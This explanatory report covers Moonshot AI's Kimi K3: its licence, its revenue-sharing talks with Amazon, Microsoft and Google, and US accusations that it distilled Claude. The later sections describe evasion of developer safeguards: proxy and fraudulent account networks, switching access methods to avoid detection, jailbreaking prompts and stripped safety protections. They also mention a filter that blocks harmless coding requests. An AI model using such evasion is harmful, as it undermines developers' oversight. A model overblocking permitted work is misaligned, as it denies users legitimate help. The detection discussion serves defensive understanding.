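# US security and policy scrutiny of American clouds hosting the Chinese AI model Kimi K3

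## What is Kimi K3, and what did Moonshot ask of the American clouds?

Kimi K3 is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code in response to requests. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced it on 16 July 2026 and released the finished model for anyone to download eleven days later. By late August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for them to run K3 in their data centres and sell access to it, with up to 30% of the revenue going to Moonshot, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Senior US officials had by then accused Moonshot of copying an American model and of illegally acquiring American chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he might put the company on a trade blacklist.

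Anyone can download K3 for free, but three of the largest companies in the world have to bargain over it, partly because of the model's size and partly because of one clause in its licence.

### The company

Yang Zhilin, an AI researcher who trained at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. Its investors include the Chinese technology groups Alibaba and Tencent and the investment firms IDG Capital and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China. In May 2026 the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned phone carrier China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE backed a funding round of more than $2 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

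That round valued Moonshot at over $20 billion. By early September the company was raising another round at $50 billion, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In a paper on K3's release, Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga cites annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June. The $50 billion valuation is more than 160 times that revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to grow very fast. A share of what the big American clouds earn from K3 would be one way to achieve that growth.

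Moonshot's planned stock market listing is uncertain. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the company had filed confidentially in Hong Kong, and one of them put the target at $3 billion. A report a week later described a dual listing in Hong Kong and Shanghai, which Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed to the need for cash and the queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. In mid-November Moonshot was still moving its investors' stakes from a Cayman Islands holding company to its Chinese operating company and had no timetable for a listing, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* (2026) reported that Moonshot, when asked about the Hong Kong plan, said it had no comment and nothing to disclose.

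### The model and its rank

On 27 July, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside a language model that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, and Moonshot describes it as the largest open-weight model in the world. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the weights and run or modify the model, subject to a licence. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the term does not mean the training data or development process is public. The leading American models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and customers send their requests to the developer or to a cloud it has authorised.

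Models take in and produce text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and developers usually charge per million tokens. The table compares the list prices of K3 and three American models when K3 was released. The scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that independently tests models on reasoning, coding and knowledge and combines the results into one index. The last column, from Taboga, shows the cost of running each model through the whole index once.

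| Model | Developer | Index score | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 57 | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 54 | $2 / $6 | $640 |

Moonshot AI itself claimed roughly third place for K3, acknowledging in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 did better on some tasks. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind comparisons run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Moonshot's own benchmark results call for more caution. K3 beat Fable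 5 by 42 to 35 on a test of long programming jobs, but Moonshot disclosed in a footnote that Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

K3 also cost more than Chinese models usually do. Gordon (2026) noted in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that its output tokens cost $15 per million, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3 also produced about 130 million output tokens on the index, while the median model needed 63 million. Because it used so many tokens, running the whole index cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though K3's price per output token was half of Sol's. K3 was also less than half as fast as Sol or Fable 5. The customers most likely to want it were those already paying American frontier prices.

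Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook K3 within days. *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that by 23 October, when Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the American models it had to match were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

How Moonshot got so close is in dispute. It is accused of distilling Anthropic's models without permission. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

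### Why most companies need a cloud to use it

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in a compact format of about four bits each. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights take up some 1.4 terabytes, and the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. To answer at a useful speed, the model needs practically all of this in the fast memory of AI chips at once. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its network consists of 896 smaller networks, and it picks 16 of them for each token, so it uses only 104 billion parameters per token, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This greatly reduces the computation but hardly reduces the memory it needs, because the next token may need a different 16.

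For efficiency, Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more AI chips with fast connections between them. A smaller installation can work, and a copy of the model card on a Dell portal lists one of Dell's servers as compatible. But few companies own even that much hardware or employ people who could keep it running, and analysts told Reuters that few customers were likely to run K3 on their own machines.

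The remaining option is hosting, in which a model runs on a cloud company's computers and customers use it over the internet. The most convenient form is a managed service, such as Amazon's Bedrock. The cloud company operates the model and charges by use, and the customer never handles the weights.

Moonshot also sells access to K3 from its own computers, but within days of the launch it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity. Taboga takes this as evidence that weights are only part of what customers buy. They also want guaranteed uptime, documented handling of their data and a supplier they can hold to a contract, none of which comes with a downloaded file. A hospital or a bank might well hesitate to send its records to a company subject to Chinese law, however good the model, but the hospital may already keep its records with Microsoft or Amazon.

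### The licence clause

This explains why Moonshot wanted the big clouds, but not why the clouds needed Moonshot, since they have the chips and could download the weights like anyone else. With earlier open-weight models, a host often needed nothing more. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that shook stock markets in January 2025, had a licence so permissive that any company with chips could sell access to it, and competition between hosts kept the price near the cost of renting the hardware.

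Moonshot AI's licence for K3 grants free permission to use, modify, distribute and sell the model, but its second section restricts one kind of business, which it calls "Model as a Service". The term covers giving third parties access to the running model, or to the means of training it further, with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose.

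The $20 million threshold applies to the entire group's revenue from all sources, not just income from K3 or AI. Amazon's grocery sales alone would exceed it. Interconnected, a blog that follows Chinese AI, called the threshold "comically low" and judged that almost every cloud that resells models would already be above it. Once a group meets both conditions, it needs the agreement for any commercial use of K3, not just hosting. That would seem to include building the model into its own office software.

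Most other users do not need an agreement with Moonshot. The definition excludes products in which the model works only inside a particular feature, such as a retailer's shopping assistant, and companies that merely pass requests on to models hosted elsewhere. Internal use is exempt for everyone, including the clouds, and so are customers who reach K3 through a partner that Moonshot has certified. A separate section requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

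The programmer Simon Willison compared the licence with the one for Kimi K2 a year earlier, whose only special condition was that naming rule. The duty to sign an agreement is new. On the day of the release, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, also counted seven providers already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to different hosts. Most charged exactly what Moonshot charged. This would be expected if each host owed Moonshot a share and had little room to undercut it, but the hosts may simply have copied the list price.

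The licence requires a large cloud company to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, but it sets no percentage and leaves the other terms open, including who bears the legal risk. Moonshot supplies K3 "as is" and disclaims any warranty that the model does not infringe the rights of others. This wording is standard in software licences, but it matters more here because Moonshot is accused of copying. A cloud company that wanted protection against an infringement claim would have to negotiate it in the separate agreement.

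### The terms Moonshot sought

The public licence therefore required Microsoft, Amazon and Google each to reach a deal with Moonshot before selling K3 as a service. The evidence that they were negotiating, and on what terms, comes from a Reuters story of 26 August, which cited three unnamed sources it described as familiar with the talks. The sources said Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. The talks were at an early stage and might not produce a deal. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond.

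The 30% is thus an opening demand, or the upper end of one, and the story does not indicate what the clouds had offered. Reuters' sources had described similar terms for other major customers, and Moonshot had reportedly signed comparable agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. The only named company with such an arrangement was Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services firm, which said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot but did not disclose the split.

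According to a single source, the points still in dispute were how to divide the revenue, access to data and the auditing of token use. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* observed that Moonshot's revenue demand reverses the usual arrangement, in which a platform takes a cut and passes the rest to the developer. Here the cloud would keep at least 70%, but would have to pay for the chips and electricity out of that.

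A good deal of money depends on auditing. The cloud both counts the tokens and pays Moonshot its share, so Moonshot would have to trust the cloud's count or find a way to check it. It would also need to verify how the cloud had classified the tokens. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens for new text but $0.30 for text that the system has recently processed and still holds in a cache, and it reports that more than 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache. Suppose a customer sends a billion tokens, receives 100 million back, and the cloud charges Moonshot's list prices. If all the input is new, the bill is $4,500 and a 30% share is $1,350. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, the bill falls to $2,070 and the share to $621.

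Reuters did not explain what "data access" meant. The Next Web took it to mean how much Moonshot could see of customers' requests and the model's answers, and expected that provision to decide the whole deal. If that reading is right, the second and third disputes are hard to settle together, because the more closely Moonshot inspects usage records to check its share, the more it may learn about who is using K3 and for what. Having an outside auditor certify usage totals would reduce this problem, but it is not known whether anyone proposed it.

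## In what ways can an American cloud offer Kimi K3, and which do so now?

Customers of an American cloud can get K3 in three ways. They can rent chips from the cloud and run the downloaded weights themselves. They can buy access from another company through the cloud's catalogue. Fireworks AI sells K3 this way through Microsoft's catalogue, where customers could buy it almost four weeks before Reuters reported that Microsoft was negotiating over the model. Or the cloud company can run K3 itself and sell access as a managed service, as Amazon has done since September.

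It matters who operates the model because the operator can read what passes through it. Encryption protects a prompt (the text a customer sends to the model) while it travels, but the computer running the model normally has to decrypt the prompt before it can answer. A server with a copy of the weights can run K3 without contacting Moonshot, the company that trained it.

| Arrangement | Who operates the model | Who can see prompts and answers | Who bills the customer | Does Moonshot earn anything? |
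|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rents chips and runs the weights | The customer | The customer | The cloud, for the server | Usually not |
| Third party sells through the catalogue (Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry) | Fireworks | Fireworks, and possibly Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably, on undisclosed terms |
| Managed service (Amazon Bedrock) | Amazon | Amazon, but not Moonshot if Bedrock's general terms apply | Amazon, by use | Reportedly a share, which Amazon has not confirmed |

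### Renting chips and running the weights

*Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a guide by three employees of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains how a customer can run the model on an AWS server. HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, has republished the guide. The customer first reserves a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Software on the server downloads the model's weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, and spreads them across the chips. A free program called vLLM then runs the model and gives the customer a web address to which its applications can send prompts.

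One of these eight-chip servers has enough memory to hold K3, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, and a customer with many users would presumably need several servers. The customer pays for the capacity it reserves even when no one is using the model. Amazon offers either a committed reservation for sustained work or a fixed block of time with no further commitment.

A companion guide, HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM*, covers a slightly smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the same type of server. According to the guide, the customer keeps its data within its own infrastructure and pays no fee per token, but has to operate a very large model. "Its own infrastructure" here means machines that Amazon owns and the customer controls. Amazon supplies the building, power and chips, and has no role in answering the prompts.

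Moonshot usually earns nothing when a customer runs K3 on rented servers. Its licence permits free internal use by companies of any size, so a bank that runs K3 for its own programmers pays only Amazon, for the server. Only a customer that used its rented servers to sell access to the model might need an agreement with Moonshot. Amazon doesn't need a deal with Moonshot to rent out the chips either, so its customers could have run K3 this way even if the negotiations had failed.

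Amazon also offers Custom Model Import, a service that runs models from weights supplied by customers. It accepts only models built on one of a fixed list of designs. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), a reference page last checked on 12 August, reports that K3's design was not on the list, so K3 did not qualify. Neither did the latest large models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba. Customers who wanted Amazon to run K3 for them therefore had to wait until Amazon added it to its own catalogue.

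### Buying from Fireworks through Microsoft

Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, choose AI models from a catalogue called Microsoft Foundry. K3 appeared there within three days of the release of its weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft handles the purchase, the customer's login and the bill. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for a fee, supplies the chips and the software that produces the answers. Fireworks offers more than 20 models through Foundry this way.

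For the customer, this looks much like buying from Microsoft, but the legal position is quite different. In its catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, Microsoft classes the service as a "Non-Microsoft Product" that runs on Fireworks' infrastructure. Microsoft and Fireworks share data, and the customer's data leaves Microsoft's systems. Microsoft's documentation on where Foundry keeps data does not apply, and the service is subject to different compliance and data-handling rules. Microsoft leaves customers to judge whether the service meets their obligations.

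A hospital that already keeps its records with Microsoft might choose K3 from the Foundry catalogue because its lawyers have approved Microsoft, and then find that it was sending patient records to Fireworks under terms nobody at the hospital had read. The records would still be going to an American company, and the catalogue terms do not provide for sending anything to Moonshot. But the hospital would have lost much of the benefit of using a supplier it already knew.

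Microsoft listed K3 in July but was still negotiating with Moonshot in late August, although its revenue is far above the $20 million at which the licence requires an agreement. Microsoft is probably relying on the licence's exemption for companies that only pass requests on to a model hosted elsewhere. If so, Fireworks would need the agreement instead, provided its own revenue exceeds the threshold, which seems likely. Fireworks does not appear to have published any terms with Moonshot, so it is unclear what it pays, if anything.

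Microsoft still had a reason to want its own deal, because running K3 itself would let it keep customers' data on its own systems and offer the model under the same terms as the rest of its cloud.

### Buying from Amazon on Bedrock

Amazon announced on 21 September 2026 that K3 was "generally available" on Bedrock, its managed service for AI models. The announcement was one paragraph in a weekly roundup on AWS's news blog, which Releasebot's *Amazon Web Services Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reprints. Amazon listed K3 among the previous week's launches, so the model probably became available a few days earlier, about seven weeks after Moonshot released the weights.

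Amazon recommended K3 for coding and office work, and noted that the model could take in up to a million tokens at once. K3 was also the first open-weight model on Bedrock to support explicit prompt caching, which lets customers mark text they expect to send again, such as the code of a large program, and pay less when they resend it.

The roundup omits most of what a cautious buyer would want to know about K3, including its price, the regions where it was available and how Amazon would handle customers' data. Amazon gave more detail in the same roundup about Google's Gemma 4, a less controversial model. It specified that on its separate European cloud, all processing for Gemma 4 would stay in one German region and Amazon would retain no data.

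AWS promises that the Bedrock models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, run entirely on infrastructure that AWS operates. It also promises not to share customers' content with model developers or use it to train any model. SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds fully managed AI models* (2025) reported much the same policy when Amazon added models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. If these general Bedrock terms apply to K3, Amazon handles customers' prompts and the model's answers, and Moonshot sees neither.

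Amazon's general data terms probably do apply to Kimi K3, but there are two reasons for some doubt. Reuters' source said that in August Moonshot and the clouds had still not agreed on several points, including data access, and neither Amazon nor Moonshot has disclosed how they settled it. Amazon's data terms also vary between models. In July it promoted Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on Bedrock as keeping no customer data by default, unlike Claude Fable 5. Amazon could pay Moonshot a share without giving up the general policy, because it could report how many tokens customers had used without handing over any of their text.

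### Has Amazon agreed to share its revenue?

Amazon has not publicly confirmed that it offers Kimi K3. The claim comes from two Chinese news items of 21 September. In *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, published by the business news service Yicai, Lü (2026) reported that the rumoured revenue sharing between Moonshot and overseas clouds had formally begun. The clouds would list Kimi models and split the proceeds with Moonshot according to how much customers used them. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* described the same arrangement.

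The TMTPost and Yicai reports should count as one piece of evidence. TMTPost published eleven minutes before Yicai, and long stretches of the wording match exactly, so both probably worked from the same text. Moonshot may have supplied it, but neither outlet named a source, quoted Amazon or gave a percentage for the revenue share. TMTPost's headline credits Amazon with an official announcement. Amazon did announce that K3 was available, but the revenue claim came from elsewhere. TMTPost also reported that a Chinese company had, for the first time, supplied a model to the world's three largest clouds for a share of the proceeds, although only Amazon had announced anything.

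Even so, the central claim is likely to be true. Amazon's revenue is far above the licence's threshold, so it could not lawfully sell K3 as a managed service without a separate agreement. It now sells K3, so it has very probably signed one. Moonshot had been asking for a share of revenue, and it is unlikely to have given Amazon the model free a few weeks later.

The amount is much less certain. Reuters reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% in August, but Amazon may have bargained it down. The Chinese reports describe a split "based on" usage, which could mean either a percentage of Amazon's sales or a fixed fee per million tokens. Under a fixed fee, Amazon would bear the full cost of any price cut, because Moonshot would still earn the same amount per token.

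According to both reports, Alibaba Cloud has agreed to a similar arrangement for its own model platform. If the reports are right, Moonshot is asking for a share from both American and Chinese clouds, even from Alibaba, one of its investors.

### Where Microsoft and Google stand

As of early December 2026, neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have announced an agreement with Moonshot. Their talks may be continuing or may have failed. Lü reported in September that Moonshot was still pursuing revenue sharing with several unnamed overseas clouds, and this seems to be the latest public report on other negotiations.

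Microsoft's customers can get K3 from Fireworks in the meantime, so Microsoft is under less pressure to settle. No comparable listing is known on Google's cloud. A customer could still rent suitable chips from Google and run the weights, since this requires no agreement between Google and Moonshot. DigitalOcean, a smaller American cloud, has a web page about serving K3 and appears to offer it too.

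The three big American clouds are in different positions, although much of the coverage in August treated them as a group. Amazon sells K3 itself. Microsoft sells another company's K3 service and sends its customers' data to that company, while Google has not announced a K3 offering.

### Earlier Chinese models on American clouds

American clouds were selling Chinese models long before K3. Amazon added DeepSeek-R1 to Bedrock on 10 March 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, less than two months after the model shook stock markets. AWS described itself in *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock* as the first cloud provider to offer R1 as a fully managed service.

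In September 2025 Amazon added five more Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and four from Alibaba's Qwen family. Shaown Nandi, a director of technology at AWS, told SiliconANGLE that open-weight models gave customers lower costs and more choice, and that he saw demand for them abroad and from American companies. In December Amazon added 18 open-weight models at once, four of them Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, as listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025).

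AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced the next batch the following February, and all six models were Chinese: DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.1, two versions of Z.ai's GLM 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Amazon advertised them as offering frontier-class performance at much lower cost. Microsoft had also carried Moonshot's models before K3. Its catalogue page for Moonshot AI listed K2.5 and K2 Thinking under Moonshot's name, whereas the entry for K3 lists Fireworks as the publisher.

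When Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, it was the third Kimi model there, and the service had offered Chinese models for a year and a half. Payment to the developer was new. DeepSeek may have gained reputation from having R1 on Bedrock, but R1's permissive licence did not require Amazon to share any revenue. To offer K3, Amazon first had to agree terms with Moonshot.

Reuters said in August that a deal could be the first big revenue-sharing agreement between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, went further in *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. He argued that a successful deal would bring a Chinese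 model into mainstream American commerce "as a rule-setter" for the first time.

Chinese models had already reached mainstream American businesses through Bedrock, so only the part of Tian's claim about setting rules can be new. He has a point there, since Moonshot's licence obliged the largest American clouds to negotiate. But Moonshot can hardly dictate terms when it needs Amazon's data centres to reach American hospitals and banks.

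Tian's comparison with older licensing deals is more useful. A developer that sells a licence for a single fee has little interest in what the buyer does with it afterwards. Under revenue sharing, Moonshot earns more when Amazon sells more, and Amazon must track usage and pay the Beijing-based company for as long as it offers the model. Amazon could take DeepSeek-R1's weights and have no further dealings with the developer, but offering K3 involves a continuing business relationship with a company that senior US officials have publicly accused of wrongdoing.

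## What do US officials accuse Moonshot of, and how good is the evidence?

US officials accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, and of using Nvidia chips that US rules bar Chinese companies from buying. They made both accusations in interviews and social media posts in late July 2026, but published almost no evidence for either. Some evidence has come from Anthropic, which in February had published an account of Moonshot distilling earlier Claude models, and from three unnamed people, who later told reporters that Moonshot had trained K3 on the restricted chips.

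### What Bessent and Kratsios said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first official to speak, telling Fox Business on 21 July, five days after Moonshot announced K3, that the administration would look into whether Chinese developers had stolen from American AI companies. If they had, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft" (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He added that the administration supported open-source models. Axios had reported a day earlier that officials were considering a complete ban on Chinese ones, but they had since distanced themselves from the report.

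Bessent also said officials were finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models", according to Reuters' *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes him as claiming "hundreds of millions of hits" against American models in an attempt to reconstruct their code and thought processes. This is far more than Anthropic's February count of 16 million exchanges for three Chinese companies together. Bessent may have included other American developers and later months, but he does not seem to have given a breakdown.

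The earlier claims were about Chinese models in general. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. He also accused Moonshot of building a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models that let it switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He made the accusation about chips in Thailand in the same post.

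By the next morning Bessent had written on X that if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Companies need a licence to supply controlled US items to parties on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department maintains. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made similar claims of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

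None of the officials objected to distillation itself. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned only the large-scale, covert kind. Whether Moonshot did anything wrong by his standard depends on how it got access to Claude, how much of Claude's output it took, and what went into K3.

### How a developer can detect distillation

A company that sells access to a model can look for distillation in its own records. A single request is rarely suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which an ordinary user might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

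Anthropic then has to work out who controls the accounts. It compares internet addresses, request metadata, payment methods and timing, and sometimes asks other companies whether they have seen the same activity. This is difficult because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers that want it buy access from resellers, who run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Any count of a particular developer's requests probably includes some mistakes.

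Outsiders can't check any of this without the company's records, but they can compare the new model's answers with those of the model it supposedly copied. They might look for the same odd phrases and mistakes, or see whether the new model calls itself Claude. These similarities are weak evidence, because people have posted so much of Claude's writing online that a developer could pick it up by accident when collecting web pages for training.

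A watermark would be better evidence. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word and chooses between them at random. A developer can use a secret key to make these choices, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can test for. If another company trained a model on enough of this text, that model might reproduce a faint version of the pattern.

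Bessent can't have found this in the case of Claude, at least if he meant the kind of watermark Anthropic has described. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, announced the watermark as a feature of future models, which the company would also add to older ones over the following months. Google had already watermarked some text from its Gemini models, so Bessent could have meant Gemini, or he could have been using "watermark" loosely for any telltale resemblance. Even a real watermark would be hard to find in a model used mainly for programming, since code leaves little freedom in the choice of words.

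### What Anthropic published about Moonshot

The most detailed public evidence against Moonshot comes from Anthropic. On 23 February 2026, almost five months before K3, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

Moonshot's requests came from hundreds of accounts, and Anthropic found that the mix of account types made them harder to recognise as a single operation. The requests concentrated on coding, data analysis, using software tools, interpreting images and operating a computer on a user's behalf. Later, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the working the model writes out before its final answer. These are especially useful for training because they contain the steps as well as the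 result. Anthropic traced the campaign to Moonshot by matching information attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic's evidence seems fairly convincing. It named the company, gave a number, explained how it made the connection and expressed high confidence. However, it did not publish the records, and it is not a neutral party. It competes with Moonshot and supports export controls on chips, and it argued in the same document that distillation makes those controls more necessary.

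It is also unclear how much 3.4 million exchanges helped Moonshot. If each of Claude's answers was 2,000 tokens long, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, a tiny amount next to the trillions of tokens of ordinary text that developers first train large models on. But developers then use far less text, chosen much more carefully, to teach models to answer questions well, and several billion tokens of good answers could make a real difference at that stage.

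Anthropic did not disclose how many of the answers Moonshot used. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which strongly supports action against the Chinese companies, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer. It also notes that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted American companies.

### The White House memo of April 2026

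The White House adopted the accusation two months after Anthropic made it. In a memo of 23 April, Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil leading American models, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He wrote that they avoided detection with tens of thousands of proxy accounts and used "jailbreaking" prompts to get around the models' restrictions. He also accused them of deliberately removing safety protections from the resulting models, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*.

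Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He did not name any company in the memo (Defense One, 2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* is a Reuters report on the same campaign, based on a diplomatic cable that Reuters had seen.

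Anthropic had named the same three companies in February. The government may have had its own intelligence, or it may have been repeating what Anthropic had told it, so the memo and the cable can't be counted as independent confirmation.

### Was there time to distil Fable?

The February account can't support Kratsios's specific claim about K3, because Fable did not exist yet. Anthropic released it on 9 June. Three days later the US government placed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. It restored access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July.

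| Period in 2026 | Could the public use Fable? | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Yes | 3 |
| 12 June to 1 July | No | 19 |
| 1 to 16 July | Yes | 15 |

Moonshot therefore could have collected Fable's answers for about 18 days before the announcement. It had another 11 days to adjust the model before releasing the weights on 27 July, but any changes made then can't explain the results that had already alarmed Washington. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates allowed Moonshot to use Fable at all. Chow also noted that Kratsios had presented no evidence that Fable's outputs went into K3.

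Moonshot must have settled K3's basic design, and almost certainly finished most of the long first stage of training, before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could use Fable. There may still have been time to use Fable in the last stage, when developers show the model examples of good answers and have it practise on tasks that a computer can mark. Developers can add new material to this stage in days or weeks.

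Collecting enough material would not have been hard. A million answers of 3,000 tokens each would cost about $150,000 at Fable's list price of $50 per million output tokens, plus a smaller amount for the questions. Spread over 18 days and 500 accounts, the requests would average about 110 per account per day, which a programmer working with an AI agent could easily exceed.

Moonshot would have needed accounts and software ready in advance, but at least one Chinese company had shown this was possible. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If Moonshot had the kind of internal platform Kratsios described, it could presumably have done the same in June.

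Moonshot's launch comparison with Fable disclosed "fallbacks", which were probably requests that Anthropic's safety filters blocked and passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that Moonshot, or someone whose results it used, had run a set of difficult tasks through Fable by 16 July. Developers routinely test each other's models, and this does not show that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, but it does make it harder to argue that Moonshot had no access to Fable.

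The fallbacks would also have made Fable less useful to copy. When Anthropic restored access, it added a filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often than before, so anyone who collected Fable's answers about code in July would have received some from Opus 4.8 instead.

Fable could have improved K3 late in training but could not have been the main source of its abilities. Earlier Claude models are a more plausible source, since Moonshot had months to use what it had collected from them. Kratsios could therefore be right that Moonshot distilled American models on a large scale but wrong about Fable.

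### How Moonshot and the Chinese government replied

In its reply to National Business Daily, Moonshot credited K3's gains to its original architecture, which anyone can inspect in the published weights. But distillation concerns what a model is trained on, and a company can train an original network on Claude's answers. Moonshot could refute the accusation more directly by letting an outside auditor examine its training data, though few AI companies in any country would agree to this.

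K3's results suggest that Moonshot did more than copy an American model. K3 beat Fable at coding in comparisons by the evaluation company Arena, which a model that only imitated Fable would be unlikely to do. Arena's head, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from the best American ones. Moonshot could still have used some distillation, since a developer can train a model on another model's answers and then improve it through practice.

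Government tests also don't show whether Moonshot copied Fable. According to Axios, the British and American AI testing institutes found that K3 performed significantly below other frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. K3 could have scored poorly even if Moonshot had copied Fable, because Fable's filters block many cybersecurity requests and Moonshot could not have learned much about the subject from it.

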